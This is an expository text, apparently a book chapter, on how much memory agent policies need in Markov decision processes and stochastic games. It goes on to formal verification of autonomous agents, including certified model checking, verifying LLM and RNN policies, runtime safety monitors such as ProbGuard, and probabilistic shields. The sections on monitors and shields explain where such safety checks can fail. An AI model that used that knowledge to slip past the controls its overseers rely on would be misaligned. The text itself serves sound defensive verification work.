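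Suppose each successful exit in the leave-or-go-on process visits the target and then returns to s₁, and the goal is to visit the target infinitely often. In a finite process, a table is optimal for this goal. Here every table fails with probability 1, because it either never leaves or takes the same risk in every round. Finite memory doesn't help, even with randomisation, because the chance of not completing a round still has a positive lower bound, so the agent eventually fails.

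An agent that leaves at s₂₀₀ in the first round, at s₄₀₀ in the second, at s₈₀₀ in the third and so on fails with probability at most

1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + … = 1/100.

The schedule is fixed in advance, so a clock is enough to follow it. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in which the risk in the i-th state is 1/2ⁱ.

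In 1979 Theodore Hill asked whether Markov policies, which use only the current state and a clock, can always come within ε of the supremum probability of visiting the target infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues showed that they cannot, using a process in which the supremum is 1 but every Markov policy achieves probability 0. The run passes a row of ever taller trees and enters the n-th with probability 1/n. Inside a tree, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe branch and a branch that may lead to target states but contains points where the run is lost for good with probability 1/(n² + 1).

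With one bit of memory, the agent can take risks until it has visited one target state in the current tree, and then play safe until the next tree. Without the bit, it can't tell when to stop taking risks. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, an earlier version of the work by Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, shows why a memoryless policy therefore fails. Let tₙ be the probability that such a policy visits a target state in the n-th tree without losing, and dₙ the probability that it loses there. Then dₙ is at least 0.008 · tₙ. The agent has a positive chance of surviving only if the sum of dₙ/n is finite, and a positive chance of infinitely many visits only if the sum of tₙ/n is infinite. The bound on dₙ makes these two conditions incompatible. Lengthening some paths so that all paths to a given state take the same time makes a clock useless as well.

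One extra bit is always enough:

| Process | Enough to come within any ε for infinitely many visits |
|---|---|
| finite | a table |
| countable, with a choice in only finitely many states | a clock |
| countable, and no run can return to a state | one bit |
| any countable process | a clock and one bit |

The policies in the last two rows can be deterministic. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) proves that a clock and one bit also suffice for every parity condition in a countable process. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* shows that if some policy attains the maximum probability of infinitely many visits, then some table attains it too. It is still open whether a clock alone is enough when the target is a single state.

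### An opponent who takes turns

Suppose that an opponent picks the action in some states and tries to keep the agent from the target. The value of this game is the supremum of the probabilities of reaching the target that the agent can guarantee against every opponent policy. It equals the infimum of the probabilities to which the opponent can limit the agent.

In a finite game where each state belongs to one player, both players have optimal tables. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) lists this among the classical results. We can prove it by discounting again. The Bellman operator now takes the maximum in the agent's states and the minimum in the opponent's. For each discount factor β, it has exactly one fixed point, and choosing a best action in each state according to that fixed point gives a pair of tables from which neither player can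 gain by deviating. There are finitely many pairs, so the same pair has this property for infinitely many values of β that tend to 1. Taking the limit along these values shows that neither player can gain by deviating from that pair in the undiscounted game.

### Simultaneous moves

In other games both players choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's current action. Suppose each player picks left or right. If they pick the same side, the agent reaches the target. Otherwise they play again. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the opponent can always pick the other side, so the agent succeeds with probability 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round succeeds with probability 1.

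This is consistent with the earlier averaging argument. Against any fixed policy of the opponent, some deterministic policy still does at least as well as a given randomised one. But that deterministic policy may depend on the opponent's policy, and the agent needs a single policy that does well against every policy the opponent might use.

### Hide or run

A runner hides behind a bush and wants to get home dry. A thrower has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower waits or throws:

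| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round | runner gets home, since the snowball is gone |
| Runner runs | runner gets home | snowball hits the runner |

Here too, a deterministic strategy guarantees the runner nothing. The thrower can wait for the known round in which the runner first runs and throw then, or wait forever if the runner never runs.

Now let the runner run with a small probability ε in every round. If the thrower throws with probability x in every round, the probability P of getting home satisfies

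P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P,

so

P = 1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

This is smallest for x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. A thrower with memory can't do better, because a throw in any round hits with probability at most ε, and if the thrower never throws, the runner eventually gets home with probability 1. The value of the game is therefore 1, and the runner can get arbitrarily close to it with memoryless randomised policies. With ε = 0.01, the runner is safe with probability at least 0.99, but needs 100 rounds on average to get home if the thrower never throws.

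No policy attains the value, even with unlimited memory. If the runner never runs as long as the thrower waits, the thrower can wait for ever. Otherwise there is a first round in which the runner would run with some probability δ > 0. The thrower can wait until that round and then throw, hitting the runner with probability δ. Each player has only two actions, but the runner can choose ε from a continuum, so there is again an infinite set of choices with no best one.

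Asadi, Brice and Henzinger study the thrower's side in *Beyond Optimality* (2026). The thrower can keep the runner's probability of getting home strictly below 1 by secretly tossing a coin at the start. After heads, the thrower never throws. After tails, the thrower throws with probability 1/2 in every round. A runner who never runs gets home with probability only 1/2. One who hides for n rounds and then runs is hit with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺², which tends to 0 as n grows but is always positive. The result of the toss has to stay secret, because a runner who knew it could run after heads and hide after tails, and so get home with probability 1. Without hidden memory, the thrower needs infinitely many memory values to keep the runner's probability below 1.

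In larger games the runner's probabilities can become extremely small. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recall that ε-optimal memoryless policies in finite games can need double exponentially small probabilities, such as 1/2^(2ⁿ). To act with this probability for n = 30, an agent would have to toss more than a billion fair coins and act only if all land heads. Writing out such a policy explicitly therefore takes exponential space. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless proved that if the value differs from a threshold by at least a given margin, there is a short proof of whether it lies above or below the threshold, and this proof can be checked in polynomial time.

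### When an optimal policy exists

The coin-tossing agent in the left-or-right game attains the value, but the runner can't. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, explain this difference for finite games. They call a state maximizable if the agent has an optimal policy from there, and prove that for every ε > 0, a single memoryless randomised policy is optimal from all maximizable states and ε-optimal from all others.

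As in a process without an opponent, a player can preserve the value and still never reach the target. In the hide-or-run game, the only choice that preserves the value of 1 against both replies is to hide for certain, but then the runner never reaches the target if the thrower always waits. In the left-or-right game, a fair coin preserves the value and also reaches the target with probability 1/2, whichever side the opponent picks.

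Bordais and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Starting from the target, it collects the states in which some value-preserving random choice has a positive chance of getting closer, against every opponent's reply that doesn't raise the value. States of value 0 also count as maximizable. No optimal policy exists from any of the remaining states. The agent must also avoid these states, which may rule out some of the choices used so far, so the algorithm repeats the search until nothing changes. If all transition probabilities are rational, a computer can carry out every step exactly.

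In *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, Kiefer and colleagues give another proof, which reduces reaching the target to avoiding a losing state. They add leaks, so that some moves lead to the losing state with a small extra probability. With enough leaks, a run reaches either the target or the losing state with probability 1. Avoiding the losing state is then the same as reaching the target, and an agent with finitely many actions always has an optimal memoryless policy for avoidance.

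We can see how this works in the hide-or-run game. If every round leaks with probability δ, the value v satisfies

v = (1 − δ) / (2 − v),

which gives v = 1 − √δ. The optimal runner runs with probability √δ / (1 + √δ). For δ = 0.0001 the value is 0.99 and the runner runs with probability of about 0.0099, which is also a good policy in the game without leaks. Leaking with probability δ has the same effect as discounting by 1 − δ. As δ tends to 0, the optimal policies tend to "always hide", which guarantees nothing. The discounting proof can't rule this out here, because there are infinitely many memoryless randomised policies.

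### Remembering the opponent's mistakes

The new proof also allows the agent to have countably many actions, as long as there are finitely many states and opponent actions. Kiefer and colleagues show that the theorem fails if the opponent has infinitely many actions. In their example, the opponent first picks a fraction q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The agent then becomes the runner in the hide-or-run game with probability q, and otherwise loses at once. The value is 1/2, since the opponent can choose q as close to 1/2 as it likes.

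By picking any particular q the opponent gives away q − 1/2, and an agent that remembers q can afford to lose some of it. If it runs with probability q − 1/2 in each round, it succeeds with probability at least

q · (1.5 − q),

which is greater than 1/2 for every allowed q. A memoryless agent has to run with the same probability whatever q was. If that probability is 0.01, the opponent can pick q = 0.501 and hold the agent to 0.496. A clock would not help, because it contains no information about q.

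If the numbers of states and of the opponent's actions are finite, every such mistake gives away at least some fixed amount, so the agent doesn't need to remember its size. With infinitely many states, the mistakes can become smaller and smaller, even if the players take turns and have finitely many actions. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* that an optimal policy, where one exists, may then need a clock and one bit of memory, and that these are always enough. They also constructed a turn-based game in which the opponent has infinitely many actions and the agent can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. But if the agent uses only a clock and finite memory, the opponent can make the agent's probability of success as close to 0 as it likes, even if the memory is hidden and the agent randomises.

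### Getting home again and again

Suppose the runner has to get home infinitely often. After each safe arrival the runner returns to the bush and the thrower gets a new snowball, and every round takes the same time. The value is still 1, because after each arrival the runner can halve the probability of running and so keep the total risk as small as desired. This requires counting the arrivals.

*Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clock alone is useless to the runner in this game. Let rₙ be the probability that a runner with only a clock runs in round n. If the sum of the rₙ is infinite, the thrower always throws, and with probability 1 the runner eventually runs and gets hit. If the sum is finite, the thrower always waits, and with probability 1 the runner runs only finitely often. In both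 cases the runner gets home infinitely often with probability 0. Finite memory without a clock is also useless.

A clock and one bit of memory are enough to come within any ε > 0 of the optimal value. The runner divides time into phases of fixed lengths and tries to get home once in each, taking half as much risk each time as in the phase before. The bit records whether the runner has already tried in the current phase, and if so, the runner hides until the next phase begins. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind exists in every game with countably many states, provided the opponent has finitely many actions in each state. If the players take turns, the policy can be deterministic.

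Less memory may be enough where optimal policies exist. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2022), in *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games*, proved that in a finite game with simultaneous moves, if the agent has an optimal policy from every state for visiting a set infinitely often, then a single memoryless randomised policy is optimal from every state. They also found that for visiting a set only finitely often, memoryless randomised policies always come within any ε of the value, but attaining the value can require infinite memory.

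## Verifying an autonomous agent against every environment

Engineers use Markov decision processes in two ways when they work on autonomous agents. If the agent doesn't exist yet, the choices in the model are the agent's, and the engineers look for a policy for it to follow. Randour notes that most researchers prefer simple policies here, because the resulting controllers are easier to understand and cheaper to build and maintain.

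If the agent already exists, its program is fixed, and the remaining choices belong to the environment, such as when a person steps in front of a robot or which request a user makes next. A policy then describes one complete way the environment might behave. The maximum probability of a collision over all policies is the agent's collision risk in the worst environment.

### From every environment to finitely many tables

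Suppose a robot's collision probability must be at most 0.05 in every environment, including those that remember everything the robot has done and those that toss coins. There are infinitely many such environments, but it is enough to check the tables, which fix one action for each state, because some table attains the maximal collision probability. If the probability is at most 0.05 under every table, it is at most 0.05 under every other policy too.

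A process in which the environment chooses between two actions in each of 20 states has 2²⁰ tables, or about a million. A verification program computes the maximum by linear programming or by iterating the Bellman operator, without trying every table, and also finds a table that attains the maximum.

If the maximum is above 0.05, this table is a counterexample. It lists one environment action for each state, so an engineer can look up what the environment does or run the robot against it in a simulator. Without the theorem, the only counterexample might be a policy that depends on the whole history, which may not have a finite description.

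For a large process, even a table can be too long to read. Baier and colleagues therefore compute small witnessing subsystems, which are parts of the process that are enough to prove the result. To show that a risk is too high, we can delete states and count every run that enters a deleted state as safe. If the risk is still too high, the remaining states are enough to show why. The method finds the smallest such subsystem using linear programming with some integer variables.

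### A robot at a doorway

A robot is trying to go through a doorway. On each attempt, the environment either leaves the doorway clear or blocks it. If the doorway is clear, the robot crosses, with a collision probability of 0.01. The first time the environment blocks the doorway, the robot waits and tries again. The second time, the robot squeezes through, with a collision probability of 0.2.

Suppose an engineer leaves out the robot's memory and writes a model in which the robot always waits when the doorway is blocked. The environment then has two tables. If the environment always leaves the doorway clear, the collision probability is 0.01. If it always blocks the doorway, the robot waits forever and never collides. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 0.01, which is correct for the model, but the model describes a different robot from the one the engineer wants to verify.

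The robot's program uses one bit of memory, which records whether the environment has already blocked the doorway. With the product construction, we make this bit part of the state. The environment can now choose separately for each value of the bit:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| clear | none | 0.01 |
| block | clear | 0.01 |
| block | block | 0.2 |

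The worst case is 0.2. An environment without memory can cause it by blocking the doorway every time. The model must still include the agent's memory, because that memory determines how the robot reacts.

Leaving out the memory makes the robot look safer than it is, but also less likely to get across. In the smaller model, the environment can block forever, so the minimal probability of getting across is 0. In the product, the robot crosses on its second attempt at the latest, and the minimal probability is 0.8.

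We can leave out the bit safely if we let the environment decide how the robot reacts to a blocked doorway. The model then includes every reaction of the real robot, so the model's worst-case risk can't be too low, and here it is again 0.2. But this method can overestimate the risk. If the door can close only once per run, the real robot never has to squeeze through, and its risk is 0.01. The model without the bit still gives 0.2, because it allows the robot to squeeze through the first time.

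The product can also overestimate the risk, because its environment's choices can depend on the whole state, including the robot's memory. The result is still a valid upper bound, as it was for components with separate information.

### Certificates for the computed bounds

The program that computes the worst case may itself contain mistakes. Chatterjee and colleagues list ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in external software. They therefore have Storm output a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For the robot with its bit of memory and the target "collision", the following numbers prove that the maximum is exactly 0.2:

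| State | Value x | Rank r |
|---|---|---|
| doorway, not yet blocked | 0.2 | 2 |
| doorway, blocked once | 0.2 | 1 |
| collision | 1 | 0 |
| across | 0 | ∞ |

To verify the upper bound, the checker needs only the values x. In each state outside the target, it computes the expected value of x after every action and confirms that none is larger than the value of x in that state. In the first state, the expected values are 0.2 for blocking and 0.01 for leaving the doorway clear. These checks establish that B_max(x) ≤ x. Since the maximal probability is the least fixed point of B_max, x is an upper bound on it in every state.

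For the lower bound, the checker confirms that x ≤ B_max(x), meaning that in each state some action has an expected value of at least x. This check alone would accept false claims. Suppose someone claims that the worst case in the model without the bit is at least 0.5. If the environment blocks, the robot stays at the doorway, where the claimed value is still 0.5, so the claim passes.

The ranks rule this out by proving progress towards the target. The target has rank 0. Every other state with a positive value must have a finite rank and an action that can lead to a state of smaller rank without lowering the expected value of x. The false claim fails this test because leaving the doorway clear lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0.01, and blocking leads back to the same state, so the rank doesn't decrease. In the table above, blocking passes the test in both doorway states.

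A lower bound on a minimum probability also needs ranks, but here every action must have a chance of leading to a state with a smaller rank. We give "across" rank 0 and the two doorway states ranks 2 and 1 as before, which lets us certify that the robot gets across with probability at least 0.8. In the model without the bit, blocking always keeps the robot in the doorway, so the doorway has no finite rank and we can't certify a positive probability.

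The checker uses exact fractions, while Storm's faster algorithms use rounded numbers. A value that is too small by one unit in the last digit can violate an inequality, even if it is accurate enough in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce this problem by rounding every result in the safe direction. They also replace each new vector B(x) with a weighted average of x and B(x), which keeps the sequence strictly increasing or decreasing for longer.

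Isabelle/HOL was used both to prove the certificates sound and to generate the checker from verified definitions. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the files or the code that builds the process from an engineer's description. Who writes the description also matters, because a certificate would still be valid if the description left out the robot's memory bit.

The tests used models from the standard Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set and others with more complicated end components. With a 15-minute time limit, an exact algorithm and the best rounded one together certified 396 of 447 instances, with upper and lower bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as the plain calculation with the exact algorithm, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with the rounded one. The verified checker usually took at most 30 seconds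 for processes with up to a million states. For processes with more than ten million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. The certificates also revealed bugs in the new code during development.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) verifies the algorithm itself, including its rounding, so nobody has to check each result separately.

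### Trained agents without memory

A neural network that chooses an action based only on the current state is a memoryless policy. We can verify it without understanding its weights. We start in the initial state, compute the network's action, add the states to which this action can lead, and repeat for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain if the agent makes all the choices in the model. If the environment also has choices, they remain open, and the result is a Markov decision process to which the theorem about tables applies.

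Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, apply this method to language models. Their program describes each state in a prompt, asks the language model for the next action, and translates the answer into an action of the process. Storm then computes the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state. With a fixed random seed, the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

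In one test, the agent has to cross a frozen lake with 16 cells without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction with probability about 1/3 and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, while a network trained by reinforcement learning did so with probability 0.18. The language models were small and ran on an ordinary computer, and current models may do much better.

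The fifth language model, Mistral 7B, had a risk of 0 because its policy never took the agent to the goal. Under that policy, the agent could reach only four cells, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. Checking the probability of reaching the goal would have shown this.

Querying the language models took most of the computing time. Verifying DeepSeek-R1 1.5B on the lake took more than four hours for a chain of 17 states, probably because the model reasons at length before it answers. The other four took at most 14 seconds each.

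The results apply only to the policy with the fixed seed. If a deployed model samples its answers at random, it is a randomised policy, and building the chain requires the probability of each action. The software that Gross and colleagues used to run the language models didn't provide these probabilities.

### Trained agents with memory

Most language-model agents keep a context of earlier observations, actions and tool results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, therefore includes the agent's memory and its history of tool calls in the state. The context has a maximum length, so the product is finite and the theorem applies. But the product can be very large. If each step has two possible observations and the context records every observation made, there can be 2²⁰, or about a million, different contexts after 20 steps.

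A recurrent neural network stores its memory in a list of real numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the mathematical model there are infinitely many possible hidden states, so building the product state by state might never finish.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the network with a finite-memory policy that imitates it. They train the network in a partially observed process and record its decisions. They then train a second network to predict these decisions using only a few discrete memory values. They extract from this second network a table of the probabilities of the next action and the next memory value for each combination of memory value and observation. The model checker Storm can then exactly analyse the product of this table and the process.

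In the following tests, the extracted policies had only three memory values. The first column gives an estimate from 512 simulated runs, and the other two give verified values. The direct solver is SAYNT, which searches for a finite-memory policy without training a network.

| Process | States | Network, simulated | Extracted policy | Direct solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
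| evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In a smaller process with 11,000 states, the direct solver did better than the extracted policy. The verified values apply to the extracted policies, not to the networks they imitate, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the extracted policy.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original network but only estimate how many of its possible hidden states would make it choose an undesired action for a given observation. Computing this number exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Enclosing the hidden states in a simple shape, such as a box, is faster, but the box can contain hidden states that no history produces, which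 can cause false alarms.

Marzari and Marchesini instead train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur and estimate the proportion from random samples. By a standard inequality, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate a proportion to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The estimate is for a single decision, so it doesn't give the probability that a run ends in a collision.

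### Learning a chain from recorded runs

If the agent's memory is too large to model, we can record its behaviour and fit a small Markov chain to the data. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for language-model agents. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain, and the recorded runs determine the transition probabilities. While the agent works, a monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

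In household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again. In driving simulations, with a threshold that caused no false alarms, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation.

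Such a chain describes the environment in the recordings, and not every environment. Suppose that people block the robot's doorway on each attempt with probability 0.1. The probability of a collision is then

0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · (0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.2) = 0.0119.

A chain fitted to many such runs predicts this risk correctly, but someone who blocks the doorway on purpose can raise it to 0.2.

The chain's predictions also depend on which facts it includes. After one blocked attempt, the robot's risk rises to 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.029. A chain that includes the robot's bit predicts this, but a chain without the bit averages over both kinds of attempt and predicts 0.0119 each time. A monitor that intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below 0.98 would therefore intervene after the blocked attempt only if its chain includes the bit.

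### Shields

A shield checks each action that an agent proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The choices in the model now belong to the agent again. Let m(s) be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state from s, and let m(s, a) be the expected value of m after action a. A common rule, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes, allows a in s if

1 − m(s, a) ≥ λ · (1 − m(s)).

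For λ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and for λ = 0, all actions are. The rule in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute threshold. It allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those within κ of the safest one.

Both rules evaluate each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that takes a small risk at every step breaks this assumption. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent can move on safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. The third step always fails with probability 0.1. One risky action gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and two give 1 − 0.9³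 = 0.271.

Suppose the total risk must be at most 0.2. The rule with θ = 0.2 allows the first risky action, because the agent could still keep its total risk at 0.19. It also allows the second, because the risk from then on is again 0.19. The agent can therefore exceed the limit even though the shield allowed each step. A shield with one bit of memory can keep the total risk within the limit by forbidding the second risky action only when the agent has taken the first. A memoryless shield can do so only by forbidding one of the two actions altogether.

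Even unlimited memory can't make a shield both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose between a safe action and a certain crash. The total risk of crashing must be at most 0.5, so an agent that crashes on only one side is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable agent must allow the crash on either side, so it also allows an agent that crashes on both, whose risk is 1. The shield can't distinguish these agents because each run reaches only one side.

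Heck and colleagues propose shields that are safe but not as permissive as possible. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's histories and the actions it proposed after them, and allows each action if the most dangerous agent the shield would then permit still meets the limit. In the coin example, it would allow the crash that appears first in the log and forbid the other. The shield can also learn from the agent's runs while in use, but it has to wait until the end of each run to change its rules, because changing them during a run may allow an agent that exceeds the limit.

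When the shield rejects an action, it switches to one of the safest actions available. As we saw for the minimum, it doesn't matter which.

The following results are for agents that ignore safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the total risk. In the first process, the agent manages a device's power, and in the second it delivers parcels by drone. The "step-by-step rule" limits how much each action may add to the minimal risk. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield didn't change.

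| Shield | Power: risk | Power: allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
| safest actions only | 0 | 77% | 0 | 21% |
| step-by-step rule | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
| from a log, memoryless | 0.155 | 92% | 0.054 | 24% |
| from a log, with history | 0.097 | 91% | 0.200 | 66% |

The step-by-step rule changed nothing in either process, so both exceeded the limit. For the drone, the shield that used the history accepted almost three times as many actions as the memoryless one. For power management, the memoryless shield was slightly more permissive. It learns faster from a log, because a decision about one history applies to every other history that ends in the same state. The new shields handled at least about 700 decisions per second, including simulation time, in processes with up to 87,000 states.

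### What the guarantee depends on

Heck and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but in practice they are often estimated from data. If the robot collided in 20 of 100 trials of squeezing through a doorway, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.13 to 0.29. To be cautious, we can let the environment choose any probability in this interval, which raises the robot's worst-case probability of a collision from 0.2 to 0.29. Although the interval contains infinitely many probabilities, the expected value is always largest at one of its endpoints. The environment therefore needs only finitely many actions, and some table still attains the maximum.

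*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such intervals to build a shield from a fixed set of data. The shield blocks an action if the probability of a violation, under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, is above a threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses more general sets of probabilities and guarantees safety with high confidence even while the agent is learning. As the agent collects more data, the sets shrink, and the shield can allow more actions.

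Small errors in the probabilities can matter a lot over long runs. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, each with a risk of 0.001, has a total risk of about 0.63. If the true risk per step is 0.002, the total is about 0.86.

"Every environment" means every way of choosing among the actions the engineer wrote down, and no interval covers an action missing from the model. In the doorway model, a person can block the robot only before it starts to cross. If someone steps in front of it halfway across and this is more dangerous, the real risk can exceed 0.2, even if the calculation has a verified certificate.

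The guarantee also covers only the event that the engineer specified. The bound of 0.2 is for one doorway. A robot that passes through 100 doorways has a collision probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, even if nobody blocks its way. If the requirement is to get across within a minute, the state must also include the time left, because the worst environment may depend on it.
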